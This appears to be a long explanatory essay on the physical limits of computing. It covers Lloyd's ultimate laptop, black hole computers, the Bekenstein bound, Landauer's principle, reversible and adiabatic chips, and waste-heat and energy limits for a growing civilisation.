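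A kilogram of matter can be compressed until it collapses into a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10<sup>−27</sup> metres, far smaller than a proton. It could still perform 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second but would hold only 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits, or nearly five petabytes, which would fit on a rack of ordinary disks. Flipping a bit would take about as long as sending a signal around the black hole, so the computation would be entirely serial.

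A one-kilogram black hole stores so little because it is extremely small, although it holds more than anything else of the same size. A black hole's capacity grows with the square of its mass, so it has no fixed number of bits per kilogram. This has caused some confusion. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, gives the ultimate laptop's capacity as up to 10<sup>17</sup> bits per kilogram. That is close to the figure for a one-kilogram black hole, and the one-litre laptop would hold about 200 trillion times as much.

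To use a black hole as a computer, someone would have to encode the problem in the matter that forms it, then read the answer from the radiation it emits as it evaporates. Lloyd estimated that a one-kilogram hole would last about 10<sup>−19</sup> seconds, long enough for some 10<sup>32</sup> operations. The method works only if evaporation preserves information.

A quarter of a century later, Lloyd was more doubtful. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) point out that the number of operations a black hole performs over its lifetime grows with the fourth power of its mass, while its memory grows only with the square. A large black hole would therefore run out of memory for the information left by its errors unless it made almost none. A one-kilogram black hole could tolerate only about one error in two quadrillion operations, and a heavier one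 would have to be even more reliable. Black holes also seem to mix every bit with every other very quickly, which makes it hard to imagine how anyone could program one or decode its output.

### The Bekenstein bound

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on memory in 1981 that doesn't depend on what an object is made of. An object with total energy *E* that fits inside a sphere of radius *R* can hold at most

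2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits

For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits, eleven orders of magnitude above Lloyd's estimate for hot light. A black hole reaches the bound exactly.

In *Limitations on quantum information from black hole physics*, Bekenstein recalls his original argument, which imagines lowering an object slowly to the edge of a black hole and using its weight to do work on the way down. This extracts most of the object's energy before the hole swallows it, so the hole grows very little. The object's width prevents anyone from extracting all the energy. Because a black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area, the hole gains at least a small amount of entropy, which depends on *R* and *E*. If the object had held more entropy than this, total entropy would have fallen, violating the second law of thermodynamics.

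The bound began as a conjecture, and its validity depends on what counts as *E* and *R*. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) describes how counterexamples arise if *E* is only the energy of the quantum fields within a region, because that energy can be negative and nothing can store a negative number of bits. In *How does the entropy/information bound work?* (2005), Bekenstein applied the bound only to complete systems with weak gravity and explained why a series of supposed counterexamples fail. In 2008, Horacio Casini proved a version in quantum field theory by measuring both entropy and energy relative to empty space. In *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026), Borsten and Kim treat the bound as the memory counterpart to a limit on how much curved spacetime can speed up computation.

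### Two hundred and fifty years of Moore's law

Lloyd ended by estimating how long computers would take to reach these limits if they kept improving at the rate of Moore's law, which he took to be a doubling every two years. Computers at the time performed about 10<sup>10</sup> operations per second, roughly forty orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop. At 3.3 doublings per order of magnitude, closing that gap would take about 133 doublings, or 266 years, compared with Lloyd's figure of 250.

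He thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long, and called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". He also warned that there is no guarantee anyone will reach the limits, however clever computer designers become. The calculation gives the earliest date at which steady doubling could end in saturation, but stagnation could come at any time before then.

### Can a computer outrun its energy?

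The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how often a system can reach a new distinguishable state. Lloyd's speed limit also assumes that every operation takes the computer to such a state. Stephen Jordan showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017) that this assumption is false.

Jordan began with a design by the physicist Richard Feynman that links a quantum computer to a counter. Fixed forces either move the counter forwards and carry out the next step of the program, or move it backwards and undo the last one. The counter behaves like a particle sliding along a line.

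A quantum particle can be spread over many positions at once. If the program has *G* steps, Jordan spreads the particle into a wave about *G* steps long. A wave this long would normally start with some of the work already done, so he adds a long stretch of idle steps before the program and another after it. The wave starts over the first idle stretch, passes over the program and ends over the last idle stretch, where the computer holds the finished answer. In one example, with 2*G* idle steps at each end, a measurement finds the correct result at least 88 per cent of the time.

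A long wave hardly changes when it moves one step. It has to travel roughly its own length before a measurement could reliably distinguish its new state from the old one, and by then it has passed over about *G* operations. The whole computation goes through only about three distinguishable states, however many steps it has. The time of each step is very uncertain, but the steps still happen in the right order because their timings are correlated. A long wave also needs very little energy, so the number of operations per second per joule grows in proportion to *G*, with no upper limit.

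In *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, Nikolai Sinitsyn (2017) gave a simpler example that uses one quantum bit, or qubit. A computer receives a long string of 0s and 1s and must name a number, either 0 or *n*, that is *not* the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 2*n*. An ordinary computer has to flip at least one bit every time a 1 arrives. Sinitsyn's qubit makes only 1/*n* of a full flip each time, so with the same driving force it can work *n* times faster. A single measurement at the end gives the answer. The problem is very specialised, but it shows that the speed limit does not hold for every computation.

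Later work has accepted the objection. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, reports Jordan's conclusion that energy alone doesn't determine how fast a computer can run. *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) makes a similar point about a quantum search method in which the system changes slowly from a starting state to the solution. The system reaches a new distinguishable state only once, so the theorem sets no strict limit on the search.

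### What survives of the limit

Jordan thought unlimited computing speed unlikely. In his designs, the forces between the parts have a fixed strength, and as the program gets longer, the energy falls but the speed doesn't rise. Raising the speed at constant energy would require forces that grow at least in proportion to *G*, so a limit on the strength of the forces might be enough to restore a speed limit. It isn't known whether any design can avoid this requirement, or whether these computations could withstand noise.

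He also suggested a limit based on space. If there is a minimum distance between bits, and signals can't travel faster than light, an operation on two neighbouring bits takes at least as long as light needs to pass between them.

Estimating the ultimate laptop's speed from the time light takes to travel between neighbouring bits gives almost the same answer as Lloyd's method. If 2.13 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits fill a litre evenly, they are about 3.6 × 10<sup>−12</sup> metres apart, and light covers that distance in 1.2 × 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds. If every bit takes part in one two-bit operation in that time, the total is about 9 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second, less than twice Lloyd's figure. The results are close because the temperature of hot light determines both how closely its bits are packed and how quickly they flip.

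The answer depends heavily on how many bits fit into the litre. If the Bekenstein bound replaces Lloyd's memory estimate, the same calculation gives about 3 × 10<sup>65</sup>. Jordan warns against using the bound this way, because the idea of distance may no longer apply where quantum gravity matters. Lloyd's estimate seems more realistic for a machine of this size. The limit is probably still near 10<sup>51</sup>, but that figure is now an estimate based on several assumptions rather than a consequence of one theorem.

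Gravity may lower the limit on computing speed, according to *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* (Gambini, Porto and Pullin, 2005). Ordinary quantum mechanics assumes a perfect clock, but a real clock needs more mass to be more accurate, and with too much mass it collapses into a black hole. On the paper's assumptions, even the best possible clock would be off by about 10<sup>−29</sup> seconds after running for one second. This inaccuracy makes quantum states gradually lose coherence, which causes errors in the computation. A computer can correct errors only as fast as it can send information out at the speed of light, so it has to run more slowly. Gambini and colleagues put the ultimate laptop's limit at about 10<sup>47</sup> operations per second when it works in parallel, and 10<sup>42</sup> when it puts all its energy into one operation at a time. The serial limit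 is lower because errors increase faster than the energy put into each operation.

Their correction is less certain than the Margolus–Levitin theorem because nobody has a tested theory of quantum gravity. It would hardly affect the computer made of ordinary matter, which could still reach 10<sup>39</sup> operations per second in serial mode and the full 10<sup>40</sup> in parallel.

Reilly and Lloyd restate the original bound as a total instead of a rate. A system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*Et*/πħ operations in time *t*, so a gram of matter could do as much in a thousand seconds as a kilogram in one. They also redefine memory as the difference between the system's maximum entropy and its actual entropy, because only bits that noise hasn't already randomised are usable. Correcting errors uses up blank bits, so a longer computation needs more of them, however rare the errors are.

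They don't discuss Jordan's objection. But when they write that quantum computers reach the bound, they take *E* to be the energy of the interactions that drive the gates. This is close to the extra assumption Jordan thought might restore a limit.

The estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, but this matters less under exponential growth. The table is based on Lloyd's figure of 10<sup>10</sup> operations per second as a starting point and a doubling every two years.

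| Limit for one kilogram | Operations per second | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus (Lloyd) | 10<sup>40</sup> | about 200 |
| One litre, with imperfect clocks (Gambini and colleagues) | 10<sup>47</sup> | about 245 |
| One litre, using all the energy in its mass (Lloyd) | 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> | about 270 |
| One litre, from the Bekenstein bound and the speed of light | 3 × 10<sup>65</sup> | about 370 |

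The highest limit is 25 orders of magnitude above the lowest, but steady doubling would cover the difference in about 170 years. If growth were hyperbolic, it would reach the highest limit at almost the same date as the lowest.

### Wires come first

The computer engineer Igor Markov argues in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) that limits like Lloyd's are too loose to constrain any practical computer. He misquotes Lloyd as giving Moore's law 150 more years, but the error doesn't affect his argument. In its roadmap at the time, the semiconductor industry expected Moore's law to last only another ten to twenty years, for technical and economic reasons.

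Markov argues that communication is a much tighter constraint. Until about 2000, most of the delay in a chip came from its logic gates, but since then most has come from the wires between them. Thinner metal wires are slower because they have more electrical resistance. By 2014, between 50 and 80 per cent of the gates in a high-performance chip only boosted signals along the wires, and a signal could no longer cross the chip in one tick of its clock.

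Better materials might relieve some of this, but a result that Fisher published in 1988 applies to any technology. In *t* clock ticks, a signal can travel only a distance proportional to *t*. Even if a job is spread across unlimited processors, the output at any one place can therefore draw on only about *t*² of them on a flat chip, or *t*³ in a solid block. Each has time for at most *t* steps, so the total work is at most about *t*³ or *t*⁴ steps. Ignoring constant factors, a job of a trillion steps takes at least 10,000 ticks on a flat chip and 1,000 in a solid block. Markov calls the gain from building in three dimensions significant but not dramatic.

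Getting data in and out is also slow. Lloyd considered a computer that stores 10<sup>23</sup> bits on individual atoms and reads them one after another at a trillion bits per second. Reading the whole memory would take more than 3,000 years. The minimum power needed to send the bits is not the obstacle, since *The Search for Technosignatures* puts it at about 10<sup>−16</sup> watts for a billion bits per second.

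Newer work mostly supports Markov. Jordan's construction weakened the limit based on energy and time, and he turned to bit density and signal speed to replace it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* finds that the minimum energy for a quantum search is exponentially lower than for a classical one, which loosens the energy limits further. Reilly and Lloyd put more weight on error correction and wasted energy. Markov would partly agree, because he too regards power as the most critical problem for chip designers. But today's chips use far more energy than the laws of physics require, so engineers still have much room to improve them.

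The speed of light leaves much less room for improvement. If every step of a job needs a signal to cross a ten-centimetre computer, the computer can do at most three billion steps a second, however good its components are. Ordinary processors already run at about that clock rate, and the only way to do such a job much faster is to make the computer smaller.

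## How much heat must computing give off?

Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would have to give off at least 2.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> watts under the Landauer limit, more than 150 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Heat would therefore limit a computer's speed long before it reached Lloyd's estimate if it erased bits as freely as today's computers do. A computer could in principle give off far less heat by erasing almost no bits.

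### Why erasing a bit releases heat

The basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so someone who knew every detail of a system's final state could work out its initial one. Erasing a bit seems to break this rule, because a memory cell that held either 0 or 1 ends up holding 0 in both cases. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that the difference between the two cases must survive in the cell's surroundings.

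We can count states to calculate the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. Suppose the cell has two possible states and its surroundings have *W*, which makes 2*W* combinations. After the erasure the cell has only one state, so the surroundings need at least 2*W* states to keep all the combinations distinct. Entropy is *k* times the natural logarithm of the number of states, so the entropy of the surroundings rises by at least *k* ln 2*W* − *k* ln *W* = *k* ln 2. Surroundings at temperature *T* must absorb *T* joules of heat for each unit of entropy they gain, so erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat.

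At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum heat from erasing one bit, *kT* ln 2, is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so one watt allows at most 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures a second. At 3 kelvin the limit is a hundred times lower, but cooling a computer on Earth doesn't reduce the minimum total heat. A refrigerator has to release the computer's heat into surroundings at 300 kelvin, and by the second law of thermodynamics even a perfect one releases 100 joules there for every joule it removes at 3 kelvin. The minimum total heat per erasure is therefore exactly the room-temperature value of *kT* ln 2.

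A perfect refrigerator would need 74 joules of work to remove each joule of heat at 4 kelvin, but Loss (2026), in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, allows about 330 for a real one. Loss points out that a computer in orbit could radiate its heat to the 2.7-kelvin sky instead. But cold surfaces radiate very little. A square metre at 300 kelvin gives off about 460 watts, while one at 3 kelvin loses less than two microwatts to such a sky. Even though each erasure at 3 kelvin need give off only a hundredth as much heat, the cold surface can support roughly three million times fewer erasures per second.

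### Tests with a single particle

Landauer's principle also offered an answer to an old puzzle about the second law. James Clerk Maxwell had imagined a demon that watches the molecules of a gas and opens a trapdoor to let the fast ones through one way and the slow ones the other. This would create a temperature difference that could drive an engine, apparently without using any energy. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, pointed out that the demon has to remember what it sees. It must eventually clear its memory, which takes at least as much energy as the sorting gained. Most physicists found this convincing, but some did not, and for fifty years nobody could test the principle directly.

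*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a full account of the first direct test, published in 2012. The experimenters held a glass bead two micrometres wide in water, using a laser that jumped back and forth between two spots 10,000 times a second. The bead settled at either the left spot, which stood for 0, or the right spot, which stood for 1, with an energy barrier between them. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier, moved the water so that it dragged the bead to the left, and raised the barrier again. In nearly every trial the bead finished on the left, wherever it had started.

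The heat was too small to measure with a thermometer, so the researchers calculated it from the bead's path and the drag of the water, and averaged over a few hundred trials. The longer the push lasted, the less heat it produced. Their fit gave 0.72 *kT* for an infinitely slow push, close to the predicted *kT* ln 2, or 0.693 *kT*. The test had some limitations, since they averaged only over trials that ended on the correct side and relied on simulations for the heat from moving the barrier.

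Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, ran a cleaner version of the experiment. A camera located a particle 200 nanometres wide every 10 milliseconds, and electrodes then applied the force that a chosen energy landscape would have exerted on it. This allowed a higher barrier, of 13 *kT*, which kept the particle from hopping back. Extrapolating to infinite time, they found that complete erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 *kT* of work.

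The more persuasive half of the experiment was a control, in which they lowered and raised the same barrier without tilting the landscape to one side, so the particle had two possible positions at both the start and the end. This took only 0.05 *kT*. The main difference between the two procedures is that only the first merges two states. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a similar result in an electrical circuit, where moving charge through a resistor without erasing anything gave off much less heat than *kT* ln 2.

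The limit applies only to averages. In both bead experiments, some individual erasures gave off less heat than the limit because random kicks from the water pushed the particle the right way.

### Erasing quickly or reliably costs more

Friction explains why fast erasures produce extra heat. The drag on a bead in water is proportional to its speed. Moving it a distance *d* in a time *τ* takes a force proportional to *d*/*τ*, so the heat, which is force times distance, is proportional to *d*²/*τ*. Halving the time doubles this heat. In the experiment of Bérut and colleagues, a ten-second push produced about 0.8 *kT* more heat than the limit.

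In *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026), Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues apply a general version of this rule to computers that calculate by letting a noisy system settle. The least energy such a system can waste is inversely proportional to the time it takes. Reaching this minimum requires steering the system along the best path, but finding that path requires knowing the final state, which is the answer the computer is supposed to find. The researchers therefore looked for methods that come close to the minimum without knowing the answer in advance.

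A reliable memory needs a high barrier between its states. In Bérut and colleagues' experiment, a bead crossed a barrier of 2.2 *kT* about every ten seconds and one of 8 *kT* about every 50 minutes. Each further *kT* multiplies the time by about 2.7, so a barrier of 20 *kT* would hold a bit for roughly 15 years. The energy in the barrier doesn't have to turn into heat. Jun and colleagues' control shows that raising and lowering the barrier slowly can recover nearly all of it.

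Ordinary computer memory cannot erase a bit with as little heat as the Landauer limit allows, according to *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (Shimizu, Chida and colleagues, 2025). Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main working memory of most computers, stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. Shimizu and colleagues built a silicon cell in which they could count single electrons, and erased it nearly 2,000 times. The cell always released more heat than the Landauer limit, even when they gave it effectively unlimited time, and the excess grew as they made the erasure more reliable.

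The bead could rest in either of two energy wells, but the capacitor has only one, and changing the voltage only moves that well. A cell that holds a bit is therefore never at rest. When the erasure starts, the charge runs down to the bottom of the well and its energy becomes heat, however slowly it gets there. Their model implies heat of about 4 *kT* for an error rate of one in 600. Extending it to one error in 10<sup>15</sup> gives about 32 *kT*, or about 45 times the Landauer limit. They expect the same problem in most circuits built from transistors and capacitors, so the practical limit for this kind of hardware is well above Landauer's.

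### Computing without erasing

Most logic gates erase information. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. The Toffoli gate avoids this by keeping its inputs. It acts on three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original three bits.

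Landauer doubted that this would help, because a computer that never erases anything fills its memory with intermediate results. In 1973 Bennett found a way to clear them:

1. Run the program with reversible gates, keeping every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the program backwards, which turns all the intermediate results back into blank memory.

The third step undoes the computation rather than erasing its intermediate results. The computer can do this without merging any states because it still holds the data from which it made each result. At the end only the input and the answer remain. Someone will eventually want to erase the answer, which gives off heat, but the amount is the same whether the program took a thousand steps or a trillion.

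This method doubles the running time and needs enough memory for the program's entire history. Bennett later reduced the memory by repeating some of the work. His method divides the program into equal stretches, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the computer's complete state at the end of a stretch. To reach the second checkpoint and leave nothing else behind, the computer needs three moves. It works out the first checkpoint, uses it to work out the second, and then undoes the first. By treating each pair of stretches as one longer stretch, it can reach the fourth checkpoint in nine moves, and by pairing again it can reach the eighth in 27. Each doubling of the program's length triples the work but needs room for only one more checkpoint. A program of 1,024 stretches takes 2,047 moves with room for 1,024 checkpoints, and about 59,000 with room for 11.

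The extra moves also give off heat unless they are infinitely slow. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, calculated which mixture of undoing and erasing uses the least energy. If erasing a checkpoint takes less energy than one reversible move, the computer should erase every time, and extra memory saves no energy. If an erasure takes as much energy as eight moves and there is room for four checkpoints, the best plan for a long program is to advance four stretches reversibly, which takes nine moves, and then erase one checkpoint. Every four stretches then use as much energy as 17 moves, compared with 36 if the computer erases after every stretch.

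As the moves get slower and give off less heat, the best plan erases less often. But a computer with limited memory still has to erase sometimes in a long program. With room for *S* checkpoints, the heat per stretch can fall only to 1/2<sup>*S*−2</sup> of the Landauer limit for erasing one checkpoint. Ten more checkpoints reduce this minimum about a thousandfold, so a computer that can run slowly enough can greatly reduce its heat by adding memory.

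### Why slow circuits waste less

A computer chip represents a 1 by charging a small capacitance *C* to a voltage *V*. An ordinary chip connects the capacitance abruptly to the supply, which turns ½*CV*² into heat however low the wire's resistance is. When the chip later discharges the capacitance to ground, the stored energy also becomes heat.

Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, explains the alternative, called adiabatic switching, in which the supply voltage rises gradually over a time *t*. The current is then *CV*/*t*. A current *I* through a resistance *R* produces heat at a rate *I*²*R*, so the total over the time *t* is

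(*RC*/*t*) × *CV*²

This has the same form as the friction on the bead. If the rise takes 100 times as long as *RC*, the natural charging time of the circuit, only 1 per cent of *CV*² becomes heat. When the supply voltage falls again, most of the stored energy flows back into the supply. Slowing down helps only up to a point, because transistors leak current all the time and so leak more over a longer cycle.

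Adiabatic circuits also need reversible logic, for a reason unrelated to *kT* ln 2. Charge can return to the supply only through transistors that are switched on, and the circuit needs the old data to switch on the right ones. If a gate has erased that data, the chip loses the full switching energy, which Thornton puts at about a million times the Landauer limit. Reversible logic could therefore save a great deal of energy even in chips that operate far above that limit.

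Since halving the speed halves the heat per operation, two chips at half speed can do the work of one at full speed and give off half as much heat. AI is a promising use for this approach because AI computations are often split among many processors (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Cooler chips can also sit closer together, so data takes less time to move between them.

### Surface and volume

Another problem for a large computer is that heat can leave only through its surface. Let *A* be the surface area and *φ* the most heat that each square metre can carry away per second.

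If every operation releases at least a fixed amount of heat *q*, the whole machine can perform at most *φA*/*q* operations per second, so its maximum speed grows with its surface area, not its volume. A large machine of this kind can run only as many processors at once as would fit in a thin outer layer, and the rest of the interior is useful mainly for storage.

Now fill the volume *V* with *N* reversible processors. Each performs *r* operations per second and releases *br* joules per operation, where *b* is a constant that depends on the design. The total heat is *Nbr*², which can't exceed *φA*, so the highest speed for each processor is √(*φA*/*bN*). Multiplying by *N* gives the speed of the whole machine:

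*R* = √(*φAN*/*b*)

Since *N* is proportional to the volume, *R* grows as √(*AV*). Making an irreversible machine ten times wider makes it 100 times faster. A reversible machine becomes about 316 times faster, because it has 1,000 times as many processors, each running a little under a third as fast as before.

The computer scientist Michael Frank found this result for adiabatic machines. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) proved that no design, classical or quantum, can do better at an ordinary temperature. Even a machine with no friction would give off heat. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli had described such a machine, in which perfectly elastic billiard balls compute by bouncing off each other and off fixed walls. Tiny disturbances grow with every collision, and Bennett calculated that the shifting gravity of turbulent gas on nearby stars would scramble the balls within a few hundred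 collisions. Correcting the errors means erasing them, which gives off heat.

Earley's own proposal uses the noise. In a molecular computer, random jostling would carry each molecule backwards and forwards through the steps of a program, with a slight bias forwards. If 50.5 per cent of the steps go forwards and 49.5 per cent go back, each step of net progress releases only about 0.02 *kT* of heat, roughly 1/35 of the Landauer limit, but the molecule takes a hundred steps, on average, to advance by one.

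This analysis treats the processors as independent, but most useful programs need them to exchange results. Earley (2021), in *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers*, found that reversible computers lose part of their advantage when their slow, randomly moving processors have to meet or share resources. A reversible machine's performance can still grow faster with size than an irreversible one's, but by less than the formula gives. Gravity removes the advantage altogether at the largest scales. To avoid collapsing into a black hole, a computer close to the size of the visible universe would have to be so sparse that its performance could grow only in proportion to its radius, whether or not it was reversible.

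### What engineers have built

In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to anything large enough to sell. DeBenedictis blames the power supply. A reversible chip draws about as much current as an ordinary one, and saves energy only if the supply can recover most of the energy it delivers on every cycle. The supply stores that energy in a coil, or inductor, and ordinary inductors lose too much of it.

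The most recent measurements come from Vaire Computing, a London company that Earley co-founded and where Frank also works. Its first test chip, Ice River, combines an energy-recycling power supply with some reversible logic. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers and 1.77 for a plain array of capacitors, at 500 million cycles per second. If the factor is an ordinary circuit's energy use divided by the new circuit's, 1.41 means a saving of 29 per cent, which agrees with the Science News figure.

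This saving came at a useful speed, but it is far smaller than the hundredfold reductions the equations allow. The circuits were also very simple. Earley told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*) that the company had put most of its effort into the supply and left the logic unoptimised, and that its second chip would concentrate on logic. Nobody has yet shown that a complete reversible processor saves energy.

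### What exists only on paper

DeBenedictis proposes replacing the ordinary coils with superconducting ones, which store energy in the motion of the charge carriers and so hold more of it in less space. He estimates that one layer could power a reversible version of Horse Ridge, a small chip that controls quantum computers at 4 kelvin. A high-end AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers. The cold controller is a sensible first use because it already sits in a refrigerator, and removing the heat it gives off takes a lot of energy.

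Thornton's RENESIS is a design program that converts an ordinary circuit into a reversible adiabatic one and tries to minimise the energy it uses. Optional extra passes improved 15 of 19 test circuits, and the median circuit needed 9 per cent less energy than the program's own default design. These figures are calculated for circuits that nobody has manufactured. They also leave out losses in the power supply, which DeBenedictis thinks are the main difficulty.

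Loss proposes storing each bit in the spin of a single charge carrier in germanium instead of moving charge through transistors. Other groups have already moved and rotated such spins with high accuracy, and have demonstrated a form of the Toffoli gate driven by a resonant signal. Loss's version uses plain voltage pulses, which should waste much less energy, but it exists only in simulation. With energy dissipation like that assumed for an existing device, it would use 125 times the Landauer limit at 4 kelvin, and Loss thinks better components could bring it below the limit. Including the energy used by the refrigerator Loss assumes, the first design would use about 560 times the *room-temperature* limit, and the improved one between half and three times that limit. Neither figure includes control electronics or error correction. The simulated gate gives a wrong result up to 0.5 per cent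 of the time, so a long computation would need many redundant copies.

### Heat as a trade

Rearranging the formula for a reversible machine's speed gives its total heat per second, *bR*²/*N*. Doubling the number of processors therefore halves the heat for the same amount of computing. With enough processors, memory and time, the heat from a given calculation can be made as small as desired, apart from the heat from correcting errors and erasing unwanted data. A job whose steps must run one after another gains nothing from extra processors, so it can give off less heat only by taking longer.

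The Landauer limit therefore sets a fixed minimum of heat for erasing information, but not for computing in general. This complicates the endpoint view without refuting it. Engineers who had perfected the computer would still have to choose between small, fast, hot machines and large, slow, cool ones. But once nobody could lower *b*, raise *φ* or pack processors more tightly, a computer of a given size would have a maximum sustainable speed, and getting more computing per second would mean building more computers.

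## How much energy, matter and time could a civilisation ever use?

Once computers are as good as physics allows, anyone who wants more computing needs more energy, matter or time. People now use about 633 exajoules of energy a year (an exajoule is 10<sup>18</sup> joules), an average of 20 trillion watts. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, for fusion reactors to release 15.8 trillion exajoules. That would last 25 billion years at the present rate, though heat limits energy use on Earth more tightly than the fuel supply does.

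### Heat on Earth

Nearly all the energy people use soon becomes heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power an object radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature *T*. Suppose the Earth absorbs sunlight at a rate *P* and people release extra heat at a rate *D*. The planet then warms until it radiates *P* + *D*, which happens at a temperature of

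*T*(1 + *D*/*P*)<sup>1/4</sup>

When *D* is small, the rise is about *T*/4 × *D*/*P*. The Earth absorbs 3.8 million exajoules of sunlight a year, about 6,000 times what people use. Its average surface temperature is 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. Present energy use therefore warms the planet by about 0.01 °C at most, and a hundred times as much would warm it by a little over 1 °C. The real rise would be larger, because the formula keeps the greenhouse effect fixed, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

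Nachtrieb and Smith use the same law to calculate that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C, which they call the Kelvin Limit, if energy use rose to 22,000 times its present level. That would take 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, and 67 years if it grew by 15 per cent, the recent growth rate of data centres.

Nachtrieb and Smith's starting temperature is too low. Their figure of 22,000 requires the Earth to begin at about 255 kelvin, its temperature as seen from space, rather than its surface temperature of 288 kelvin. Correcting this halves the energy needed, but at 15 per cent growth it brings the date forward by less than five years. The growth rate is a bigger problem, because they apply it to all the world's energy, while data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. Data centres growing at 15 per cent a year would need at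 least 28 years to reach the 633 exajoules at which the calculation starts.

However, the blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface reached boiling point. Warming it by 10 °C would take only about 890 times present energy use.

Solar power avoids only some of this heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe because they only redirect energy that the Earth already receives. But the Earth reflects 30 per cent of its sunlight, and dark panels would absorb some of that. If panels covered the whole planet and reflected nothing, the average temperature would rise by about 27 °C. Collectors in orbit that beamed power to the ground could add more heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, found that energy use growing at about 1 per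 cent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, whether the energy came from the planet or its star.

In a sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) calculate a much shorter time, 6.5 years. They assume the world is 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming, beyond which they expect ecological collapse. At 4.76 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules per degree, warming by another 0.3 °C would take 1.42 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. The Earth currently absorbs 2.19 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules a year more than it radiates, so it would accumulate that much heat in 6.5 years.

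The arithmetic is right, but this imbalance has little to do with computing. Zhu and Zhu name carbon emissions as its main cause and call AI's heat a minor factor. All human energy use amounts to about 3 per cent of the imbalance, and data centres to less than 0.05 per cent, so heat from data centres brings the date forward by about a day at most. Zhu and Zhu also suggest that unrestrained AI growth might use up the margin in four to five years. To do that even in five years, AI would have to give off, on average, ten times as much heat as all present human energy use.

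### Forty-four doublings to the Sun

In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed classifying civilisations by how much energy they control. A Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star, perhaps by surrounding it with a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of separate solar collectors in orbit. The collectors could power computers in space, where the waste heat would not warm the Earth.

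The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, which is 1.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> times the world's present energy use. Energy use would have to double 44 times to reach that level. At a steady annual growth rate *r*, this would take 30.6/*r* years, where 30.6 is the natural logarithm of the ratio. The table applies this formula to all the world's energy use, which grew by an average of about 2.1 per cent a year between 1964 and 2024.

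| Level of energy use | Multiple of today's | Years at 2.1% a year | Years at 15% a year | Years if it doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 1 °C | 85 | 210 | 30 | 6 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 10 °C | 890 | 320 | 45 | 10 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 8,600 | 420 | 60 | 13 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to 100 °C | 11,000 | 430 | 62 | 13 |
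| The Sun's whole output | 1.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1,430 | 204 | 44 |

### How fast could industry double?

Annual doubling is far outside historical experience, but several analysts think robots could achieve it by building more robots. *The Industrial Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, describes a possible path in which AI systems first direct human workers, raising output perhaps tenfold. Once robots could do all physical work, including making more robots, the number of people would no longer limit growth.

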